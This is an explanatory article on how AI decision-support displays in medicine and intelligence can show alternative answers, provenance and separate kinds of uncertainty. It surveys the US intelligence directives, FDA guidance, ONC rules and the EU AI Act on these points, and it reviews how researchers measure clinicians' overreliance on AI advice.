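# Showing alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties in AI decision-support displays

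## What a single confidence score leaves out

A decision-support display is the screen or text through which an AI system informs a person who makes the final decision. Such systems have spread through healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring, where full automation often seems too dangerous. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of studies with human participants, reports that the system usually supplies a prediction or recommendation, which the person may follow or ignore.

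AI decision-support displays often show only an answer and a single confidence score, a number or label for how likely the answer is to be right, with no account of why. They can also show the model's track record, an explanation, or some account of its uncertainty. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, observed that most clinical systems merge different kinds of uncertainty into one score. *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* (2025) describes such a design, in which the model's probability for a diagnosis also serves as its confidence score, and the software flags cases in a middle band (between 0.4 and 0.6, for example) for special attention.

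In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath and slightly feverish, and the hospital's software analyses her chest image. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to pneumonia, 0.25 to pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), 0.10 to collapsed lung tissue and 0.05 to everything else. The doctor on duty sees only "pneumonia, 60%".

If the score is well calibrated, stated confidence matches actual frequency, so sixty of every hundred patients whose images produce "pneumonia, 60%" have pneumonia. Calibration is useful, and many systems lack it. But the doctor can only estimate from it how often the system will be wrong. The score doesn't show what he would miss in the other forty patients, or what he could do now to find out whether this patient is one of them.

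### The runner-up

An alternative is a rival answer, interpretation or course of action that a display shows beside the system's first choice. In the invented case, the obvious alternative is pulmonary oedema, which accounts for 25 of the missing 40 percentage points. If the 40% had been spread over twenty rare conditions at 2% each, the doctor would have had little to act on.

That matters because the treatments differ. Doctors treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics. Pulmonary oedema often comes from a failing heart, and doctors usually treat it with a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The intravenous fluids that a patient with a serious infection might receive can make oedema worse. A doctor who sees oedema at 0.25 can ask about heart disease, look for swollen legs and order a heart ultrasound, and may hold back on fluids in the meantime. A doctor who just sees "60%" has only a general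 reason to be careful.

(Probability isn't the only thing that makes an alternative worth showing. Somewhere in the "everything else" at 0.05 there may be a condition that kills within hours if nobody treats it, and a list in order of probability would put it last.)

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven physicians in Belgium for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Several said that AI tends to produce an answer even where a physician would stay uncertain or keep multiple possibilities open. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

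### Where the answer came from

Suppose the software reached its 60% partly by comparing today's image with one from two years ago and treating a shadow in the right lung as new. The shadow could have appeared last night, which fits pneumonia, or it could be a scar from an illness eighteen months ago. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia, 60%" has no reason to ask how old the earlier image is. If he knew, he would look for a more recent one, perhaps from another hospital, and ask the patient whether she had been ill in between. If he found no newer image, he would rely less on the software's finding that the shadow is new.

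The date is part of the output's provenance, which is the record of where the output came from. That record covers the sources, who has held them and how good they are, as well as the steps and the model that produced the output. Data lineage is the part of the record that traces data from its origin through each transformation to the output. Usage varies, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook in preprint (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), treats the two as separate, using lineage for what happened to the data and provenance for where the data came from and under what rights. The wider sense of provenance is more convenient for a display because the doctor wants to know whether he can rely on what went into the answer.

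Their worked example shows why the data's transformations matter as well as its origin. A cleaned data table looks complete but contains six values that nobody observed, because a processing step filled the gaps. A later user can discover this only from the lineage record. Similarly, the software might have replaced the chest patient's missing temperature reading with an average. The doctor would want to know that before counting her "fever" as evidence for pneumonia, and he could take her temperature in a minute.

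Provenance also affects whether a doctor can check an output. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026), a conceptual paper on clinical reasoning, draws on an ethnography of radiologists who used AI tools in three hospital departments. The radiologists who questioned the software's marks worked with chest scans, where they could scroll through adjacent slices, change the contrast and compare with earlier imaging. A single hand X-ray offered almost no such ways to check, and there the questioning broke down. An earlier chest image is therefore one of the doctor's few independent tools, and its age limits how useful it is.

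### Two ways to arrive at 60%

The remaining omission is less obvious than a missing diagnosis or a missing date. Consider two versions of the patient.

In the first version, the patient moved during the exposure and the image is blurred. What is visible could be infection or fluid, and an experienced radiologist would hesitate over it too. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. In the second version, the image is sharp, but she has a severe curvature of the spine and the training data contained hardly any chests like hers. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model (or an analyst) does not know, and more or better information could reduce it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) gives similar examples, with motion artefacts for aleatoric uncertainty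 and rare tumour subtypes for epistemic uncertainty.

Both versions can produce the same "pneumonia, 60%", but the doctor should respond to them differently. In the aleatoric case, Hekler and Buettner recommend managing the risk and accepting that some variability will remain. In the epistemic case, they recommend gathering more data, consulting an expert or not letting the system decide. For the patient with the curved spine, the doctor would therefore set the 60% aside and ask a radiologist, who may well find the image easy to read. A second opinion helps less with the blurred image, because the radiologist sees the same blur.

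Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, turned this idea into rules for a clinical system. In their example, an output has a 20% uncertainty bound. If the uncertainty comes from a missing laboratory value that is easy to obtain, the system should request it. If the data are complete and the uncertainty comes from biological variability, the system should recommend standard care and discourage further tests. The response also depends on the stakes, so an uncertainty acceptable in low-consequence triage would send a decision about cancer surgery back to a human. The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on clinicians.

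The rule about discouraging tests makes sense for a patient whose response to a drug nobody can predict. It makes much less sense for the blurred chest image, where the sensible step is to retake the image. Hekler and Buettner count measurement noise as aleatoric, and a blur is measurement noise. When engineers call this sort of uncertainty irreducible, they mean that more training of the model won't reduce it, but the person operating the X-ray machine may still be able to.

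The categories also overlap with provenance. Zikos and colleagues class missing patient data as epistemic uncertainty because someone can obtain the data. On that view, the age of the two-year-old comparison image is both a fact about provenance and a source of epistemic uncertainty. The overlap does no harm as long as the display leads the doctor to look for a newer image in either case.

Epistemic uncertainty does not reliably lower the score either. Hanhart and Zohar give the example of a 0.94 from a model whose probabilities are consistently off for one group of patients, one type of scanner, or images of a quality that its training did not cover. They argue that a confidence score cannot show when a system is operating outside the conditions in which it was validated, which is what a clinician most needs to know. The patient with the curved spine might just as easily have received a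 result of "pneumonia, 94%", and a rule that flags only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would then have missed her. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (2026) proposes addressing this by reporting beside each prediction how far the new patient is from the patients in the training data.

A display with decomposed uncertainty shows the components of uncertainty separately, by cause, instead of as one total. Engineers can estimate these components in several ways, such as measuring how much the predictions of separately trained models differ. If a display doesn't separate them at all, clinicians can misread it even when it shows more than a single score. Hekler and Buettner describe heatmaps that mark the regions of a medical image where a model's confidence is low. The low confidence often reflects limited training data, but clinicians then assume the marked region is medically difficult.

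### A reviewer who approves everything

These omissions matter mainly because doctors may rely on the software instead of examining each case independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says aviation researchers described it first. The term has since entered European law through the EU's AI Act, which describes it, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system.

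The resulting behaviour is overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) uses the term this way and distinguishes it from trust, a person's judgement of how competent the system is. For example, a doctor who dislikes the software can still sign off its mistakes at the end of a long shift.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows an incorrect recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation did not alert them. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 60%" risks both. He may give antibiotics to a patient who has no infection, and he may never examine her heart because the screen did not mention it.

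Of a hundred patients with this same display, forty do not have pneumonia. A doctor who approves every output approves all forty errors, the same number the software would have made alone. The review takes the doctor's time without preventing any errors. It may even leave the hospital worse off than before, if colleagues who treat the patient later take the doctor's signature as evidence that somebody checked.

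Hanhart and Zohar similarly argue that in the departments in their ethnography where radiologists either accepted the software's output without scrutiny or dismissed it without engagement, the effect was indistinguishable from automation. A doctor who rejected every output would avoid the forty errors but also lose the sixty correct answers. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and this requires doctors to tell the two apart.

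Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard or override a high-risk system's output, but an overseer can't catch errors this way without some means of noticing when to step in. Verfassungsblog (2025), in a discussion of EU technology law, warned that human overseers can easily become "mere rubber stampers", particularly when systems are complex. The display is part of the design of oversight, and EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, concluded that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation.

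### The claim, and the worry on the other side

The claim to test is that showing alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties improves scrutiny. Scrutiny means examining an output before acting on it, and researchers can look for it in checking behaviour and in the rejection of wrong outputs. (Both matter. A doctor who opens every panel on the screen and then accepts the same forty errors has gained nothing.)

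A visible runner-up gives the doctor something to compare with the first choice, the age of the comparison image gives him something to check, and a stated cause of uncertainty suggests what to do next. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) argues that showing epistemic uncertainty, the limits of a model's knowledge, for each case lets clinicians recognise when to trust a prediction and when to draw on their own or additional expertise. It adds that the estimates must track the evidence, and warns that some common methods do not guarantee this. Showing low epistemic uncertainty for the patient with the curved spine would be worse than showing no estimate.

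Zikos and colleagues say what result would count against their version of the claim. The premise needs revision if clinicians who use such an interface do not order fewer inappropriate tests or commit fewer protocol violations than clinicians with a standard system.

The opposing worry is that extra detail might persuade people to check less. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* notes that a fluent explanation can make advice more credible even when the underlying reasoning is weak. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that people put less effort into forming their own interpretation when they are given a coherent recommendation. A list of alternatives could have the same effect. If the doctor sees that the software has included oedema and ranked it second, he may treat the question as settled.

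Extra detail might also overload clinicians. Hekler and Buettner want systems to separate the two uncertainties, but warn that uncertainty information competes for limited working memory under time pressure and that clinicians may ignore it. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, says that extra load uses up the capacity for critical evaluation and automation bias rises. On this account, the doctor with eleven patients waiting would glance at four probabilities, a date and two kinds of uncertainty, then go back to relying on the largest number on the screen.

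Persuasion and overload need different fixes. A shorter display would help the overloaded doctor but might not help the persuaded one, who read all of it and became more certain that the patient had pneumonia.

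## What rules in intelligence, medicine and AI law require a display to show

The most detailed rules on what to show come from US intelligence. Officials wrote them for reports by human analysts, but they cover alternatives, provenance and separate uncertainties. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has since extended them to AI. US medical regulators ask for some of the same information in return for lighter regulation. The EU's AI Act applies to many more fields but is much less specific.

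### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), binds every US intelligence agency. It contains nine "tradecraft" standards for written analysis, and three of them match quite closely what "pneumonia, 60%" leaves out.

Under the standard on sources, analysts should identify what a judgement rests on and describe anything that affects its quality, such as the age of the information, gaps in it, possible bias in a source, or possible deception by an adversary. Under the standard on alternatives, they should identify and assess plausible rival hypotheses. ODNI considers this especially important when an unlikely event would have a large impact, so an analyst in the emergency department would mention the rare condition that kills within hours even though it ranks last. Analysts should also name indicators, which are observations that would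 change how likely an alternative is. For the chest patient, swollen legs would be an indicator of oedema.

The standard on uncertainty separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence (or analytic confidence), which is how sound the basis for that probability is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. Someone guessing at an election in a country without polls might also say 50%, but with hardly any confidence. The two need different responses, because more research could change the election figure a lot but wouldn't change the coin figure much.

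For likelihood, analysts must pick their words from one of two scales:

| Probability | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

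On the first scale pneumonia at 60% is "likely" and oedema at 25% is "unlikely". (The second word is a little worrying for a doctor deciding whether to give fluids, since one patient in four is a lot of patients.)

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst who uses a label like "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may think "high" describes the danger. Researchers have since tested how readers interpret confidence and likelihood when they appear together. A screen that printed "pneumonia, 60%, low confidence" on a single line would risk the same confusion.

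ODNI also asks analysts to note the causes of uncertainty and explain how each affects the judgement. Its examples include knowledge gaps, old or limited information, and the nature of the issue. This is close to decomposing uncertainty, though the directive does not use the aleatoric and epistemic categories or require a number for each cause.

### The Iraq estimate and the standards that followed

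In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the agencies had not adequately explained to policymakers the uncertainties behind their judgements. For example, the claim about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi informant whom German intelligence controlled and American analysts had not questioned. A policymaker who read only the firm conclusion couldn't tell how weak the evidence for it was.

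Congress passed an intelligence reform act that December, in response to the September 11 attacks as well as to Iraq. According to ODNI, the act required the office to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished reports, and the analytic standards followed in 2007. Separating likelihood from confidence addresses the kind of failure the Senate committee described, because an analyst who has to rate the evidence apart from the conclusion has a harder time using confident wording to hide a weak source.

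The estimate is a less encouraging precedent for showing alternatives. It printed dissents from analysts at the State and Energy Departments, who doubted that a set of aluminium tubes had anything to do with a nuclear programme. Other agencies took the tubes for centrifuge parts, and that mistaken interpretation still prevailed.

A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), sets out how to show provenance. Analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgement, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. They must also briefly describe the source where its quality matters, or where its information dates from a significantly different time than its publication. The equivalent for the chest software would be a note reading "comparison image two years old" beside the finding that the shadow is new.

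ODNI strongly encourages a third item, a summary of the sources. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgements, and where they corroborate or conflict. But analysts should avoid exhaustive source lists, and Directive 203 has them put one clear main message at the top. Both instructions would help the overloaded doctor. In a crisis, an agency may send a report without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days, which helps later reviewers more than the person who had to act on the first version.

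### AI-produced analysis and defence

Neither directive was about AI when ODNI signed it. In December 2024, Federal News Network reported, ODNI issued a more detailed citation standard for public and commercial data that also covers AI-generated reporting, classification models (models that sort items into categories) and generative AI. It replaced a 2017 document that ODNI had not made public. The new standard is public, so software companies can read what intelligence customers will need from them.

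ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from January of that year, goes beyond citation. It requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet Directives 203 and 206, "when relevant". An analyst can't describe sources or explain causes of uncertainty if the tool never passes them on, so a system that returns a bare answer and a score is a poor fit. The directive also obliges agencies to:

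- maintain traceability between the data that goes into an AI system and the outputs that come from it, as far as practicable;
- track the provenance of each AI system over its lifetime and register its models in a central inventory;
- tell recipients, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it;
- let staff review, challenge and reject AI findings when appropriate.

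ODNI also called for minimum standards for documenting training data, including synthetic data and values imputed to fill gaps. This leaves designers a lot of freedom, because a registry entry that an analyst could look up satisfies the provenance duty even if her screen shows nothing about the model.

Within defence, the directive applies to the military's intelligence agencies. It exempts AI that a department provides to such an agency if the agency neither uses it for intelligence nor runs it on intelligence networks. A logistics tool on an ordinary military network could therefore be exempt.

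The best-known US commitment on nuclear command dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not specify what that human should see. A duty officer who sees only "missile launch, 94%" is in the loop but has been given no reason to question the warning. The officer would have a reason if the display also showed that the warning came from a single satellite and that a second sensor, which should have detected a launch, had detected nothing.

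### The FDA guidance on clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last updated on January 29, 2026. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a developer may meet the criteria in another way. The guidance therefore describes what a developer should show to stay outside device regulation, not a minimum standard for every medical display.

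The chest-image software can't qualify because the first criterion excludes anything that analyses a medical image. One of the agency's examples of a device is software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image. Adding oedema to the screen would not change the chest-image software's status. The guidance doesn't cover which FDA requirements apply to software once it counts as a device.

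The hospital might instead buy a program that doesn't process the image but uses the patient's symptoms, temperature, laboratory results and the radiologist's written report. The FDA would generally treat all of these as medical information, so whether the program counts as a medical device would depend on the remaining criteria.

The third criterion requires software to support the clinician's judgement rather than direct it. Software can meet this by offering a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not by giving a single specific diagnosis or treatment. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The agency kept its general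 approach in 2026 but added an exception. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The program may show several diagnoses, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The agency gives no number for that phrase, but 25% clearly isn't highly improbable, so the hospital's program should list oedema. The unreliable 94% that Hanhart and Zohar warned about is a harder case. If a developer uses the model's own probabilities to decide when alternatives are too improbable to show, the program will hide them more often with an overconfident model than with a well-calibrated one, and it will hide them in the cases where the doctor needs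 them.

The fourth criterion is about provenance. The clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. To meet it, the agency recommends that developers give, in plain language:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good they have to be;
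- how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies;
- information about the individual patient, including anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs.

Only the last item has to appear in the software's output. The others can go in the labelling, which a doctor may not open during a shift.

The agency's examples show how much detail it expects. In one, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and comes with a clear statement of its purpose and users. It still fails because the clinician can't see which inputs it took from the record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, fails because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies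 behind it or identify which studies best match the patient.

One program that meets the guidance, for chronic lung disease, uses the patient's age and daily steps and reports limitations such as days with missing step data and high variability from day to day. The missing days are a source of epistemic uncertainty, while the variability may be aleatoric. Under the guidance, both should appear, but developers do not have to classify them or calculate their size.

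FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says this criterion's 2022 disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because companies feared revealing proprietary information. Under the 2026 text, developers should still provide adequate background on sources, whether or not the software is proprietary. The text also recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate, to avoid overload.

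Software can fail the fourth criterion because of time pressure, whatever its screen shows. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people can't consider other information, so it does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as reviewable. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The agency's examples of exempt software include a list of diagnostic and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms, provided the clinician can review its basis. The hospital's program could be a device or exempt, depending on whether its developer intends it for patients who can wait.

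### The rule on source attributes

A separate US rule covered predictive tools in electronic health records. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, issued certification criteria for "decision support interventions" in January 2024. Developers of certified record systems that supplied a predictive tool had to provide "source attributes" for it, often called a model card in the industry, such as the tool's purpose, the data behind it and its performance in validation. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* said the aim was to give clinicians a consistent baseline of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe. At the time, certified systems supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

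This is provenance for the tool as a whole. A doctor could have learned from the chest software's model card that the training data contained few patients with severe curvature of the spine, if the developer had recorded that. But the card would have been the same for every patient, so it would not have shown that today's comparison image was two years old.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. In December 2025, it proposed removing the model-card requirements in full as part of a wider cut to certification, according to its fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, was narrower than the proposal in most respects, removing 14 of the programme's 60 criteria rather than the proposed 34, but it kept the proposal to remove the model-card requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements,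 Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from December 28, 2026.

Certification was always voluntary, though US hospitals and doctors need certified systems to earn some Medicare payments. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that they may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. A hospital that wants model cards will have to ask for them when it buys the software.

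### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information about its training data. As with the FDA's labelling, much of this can appear in a document instead of on the screen.

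Article 14 is more directly relevant to the display, because it covers the interface through which people oversee the system. Overseers must be able to override an output, understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. How far the provider must go depends on the risk and the context. The article doesn't mention alternative outputs or causes of uncertainty, though a designer could reasonably argue that nobody can interpret "pneumonia, 60%" correctly without knowing the next most likely diagnosis or why the system is uncertain. A provider could also meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning message, but a doctor can be aware of the bias and still have it.

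These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Whether anyone has to show that users benefit

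The rules differ considerably in which of the three elements they cover, and none requires developers to show that a display helps people catch more errors.

| Rule | Binding? | Alternatives | Provenance | Separate uncertainties | Evidence of benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Yes, on US intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Directive 206 | Yes, for report types that agencies designate | No | Yes | No | Not required |
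| Directive 505 | Yes, as issued in January 2025 | Through Directive 203 | Yes | Through Directive 203 | Not required |
| FDA guidance | No, but the statute behind it is | Yes, unless only one option is appropriate | Yes | In part, through missing or unusual inputs | Usability testing "in some cases" |
| US source-attribute rule | For certified developers, until December 28, 2026 | No | Yes, for the tool as a whole | No | Not required |
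| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | In part, through the instructions | No | Not required |

ODNI comes closest to regularly checking whether the rules help readers make better judgments. It evaluates hundreds of finished reports from across the agencies and interviews senior customers. But the evaluations measure whether analysts followed the standards, and a customer can be satisfied with a report that misled them. The FDA's usability testing would involve clinicians, but it would test whether they can review the basis for a recommendation, and a clinician who can do that might still accept a wrong diagnosis.

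When ONC proposed dropping source attributes, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The lack of demonstrated utility is a fair complaint about a disclosure rule, but it doesn't show that the disclosures were useless. The 2024 rule made developers publish information without making anyone measure what clinicians did with it, so evidence of utility would probably be lacking whether or not the model cards helped.

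## How scrutiny is measured, and what a single score achieves

A hospital has to test a display on people to know whether it helps them catch errors. The two most useful numbers are the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Researchers also record final accuracy, the time people take, how confident they are, and what they do to check the output, such as clicking and searching.

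### Two displays with the same accuracy

Suppose two groups of doctors review the same 100 chest images with different displays, and the software is right about 80 of them. The doctors decide only whether each patient has pneumonia, so a doctor who rejects a right output makes an error, and one who rejects a wrong output is correct.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
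| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Overall agreement with the software | 92% | 84% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 15 points | 30 points |

Both groups make 80 correct decisions, the same number the hospital would get by using the software alone, so final accuracy can't distinguish the displays. But the doctors with display B catch twice as many of the software's errors, and they also overrule eight right answers instead of four. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs reflects this difference. A doctor who accepted outputs at random would have a gap of zero, regardless of how often he accepted them, and a doctor who never made a mistake would have a gap of 100 points.

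Whether B is the better display depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the errors under A do 52 units of harm and the errors under B do 44. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the hospital has no reason to prefer either display.

The doctors using B might be more suspicious rather than better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two by converting the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs to positions on a normal curve and taking the difference, called d′. It is 0.80 for A and 1.03 for B. If the doctors using A became more suspicious until they accepted only 90% of right outputs, under this model they would still be expected to accept about 68% of wrong ones. The doctors using B accept 60%, so they are somewhat better at telling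 right from wrong as well as more suspicious.

The example can overstate the benefit of scrutiny because it assumes that every rejected error leads to a correct decision. When there are more than two possible answers, a doctor who rejects "pneumonia" still has to find the right diagnosis, which is one reason to show a runner-up. If only half of the rejected errors end in a correct answer, A produces 78 correct decisions and B produces 76, so B has better scrutiny but worse accuracy.

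### Trust, agreement and switching

Asking doctors whether they trust the software is much easier than testing them on cases with known answers, but what people say about advice can differ from what they do with it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI advice, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses.

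A hospital that relied on a survey would have concluded that its radiologists were suitably sceptical of AI. In fact, 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine. (Two cases per person is too few to label anyone as gullible, but the group figures are still worrying.)

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They point out that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or have to use one they distrust. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, since none of these shows whether people followed the right advice.

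An experiment on skin cancer shows the problem with using agreement as a measure. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 laypeople each judged 15 photographs of moles, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Their final answer matched the AI's in 569 of 750 judgements, or 76%. But in 369 of those, the participant had already given the same answer before seeing the suggestion, so the AI could have changed only their confidence.

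Researchers try to avoid this by counting only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The switch fraction, as it is often called, is the share of these cases in which the person then adopts the AI's answer. For numerical answers, researchers use weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between the person's first answer and the AI's suggestion that the person then moves. A doctor who planned a dose of 10 mg, saw a suggestion of 20 mg and settled on 15 mg has a weight of advice of 0.5.

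Neither number is very informative until researchers split it by whether the advice was right. Participants in the skin-cancer experiment switched to the AI's answer in 200 of 375 disagreements. They switched in 46 of the 86 disagreements where the AI was wrong (53%) and in 154 of the 289 where it was right (also 53%), so they were no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

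The paper's counts also give the two acceptance rates used in the chest-image example. Participants ended up agreeing with 460 of 600 right suggestions (77%) and 109 of 150 wrong ones (73%), a gap of four points, compared with 15 points for Display A, which looked poor.

Measuring whether people switch answers requires them to commit to one before they see the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 60%" before committing to an answer may scrutinise the output less than a participant who has just written down "no pneumonia", so these experiments may overstate how much scrutiny a display would get on a ward.

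### Checking and confidence

Acceptance rates don't show whether a doctor who accepted a wrong output misread the evidence or never looked at it. Gaube and colleagues thought physicians could have solved one of their harder cases by adjusting the image's contrast and magnifying it. A log of those actions would distinguish between the two errors, which need different remedies.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend similar records for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM's answer may be partly right, so users often don't make a single accept-or-reject decision. They suggest tracking whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions, and planting errors to see who catches them. Low checking with high reliance may indicate overreliance even when the other measures look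 fine. Frequent checking doesn't rule out overreliance, since someone can click on every source and still accept the mistake. Time is even harder to interpret, because a slow response from the user could come from careful checking or from a confusing screen.

Confidence scores are useful mainly when compared with accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy further. A designer who measured only confidence would have credited the explanation with the improvement.

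People's confidence can also follow the AI's. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was correct had a smaller effect. With no explanation, for example, their confidence averaged 5.86 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong.

Few medical studies combine these measures. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) found 45 studies of clinicians published up to May 2025 that met their criteria. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two measured overreliance by reporting how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice.

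### The best possible use of the same information

A doctor cannot reject every wrong output if nothing available to them distinguishes the wrong outputs from the right ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible.

Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 cases and the doctor, working alone, is right in 70. They agree in 66 cases, of which 58 are right. They disagree in the other 34, where the software is right 22 times and the doctor 12 times. The display shows a score, which is high in 20 of the disagreements and low in the other 14. The software is right in 17 of the high-score disagreements but only five of the low-score ones.

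Someone who had to follow either the doctor or the software, and the same one in every case, would choose the software and get 80 right. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the software when the score is high and the doctor when it is low, and gets 58 + 17 + 9 = 84 right, which is the rational benchmark. Combining the two can therefore add at most four correct answers.

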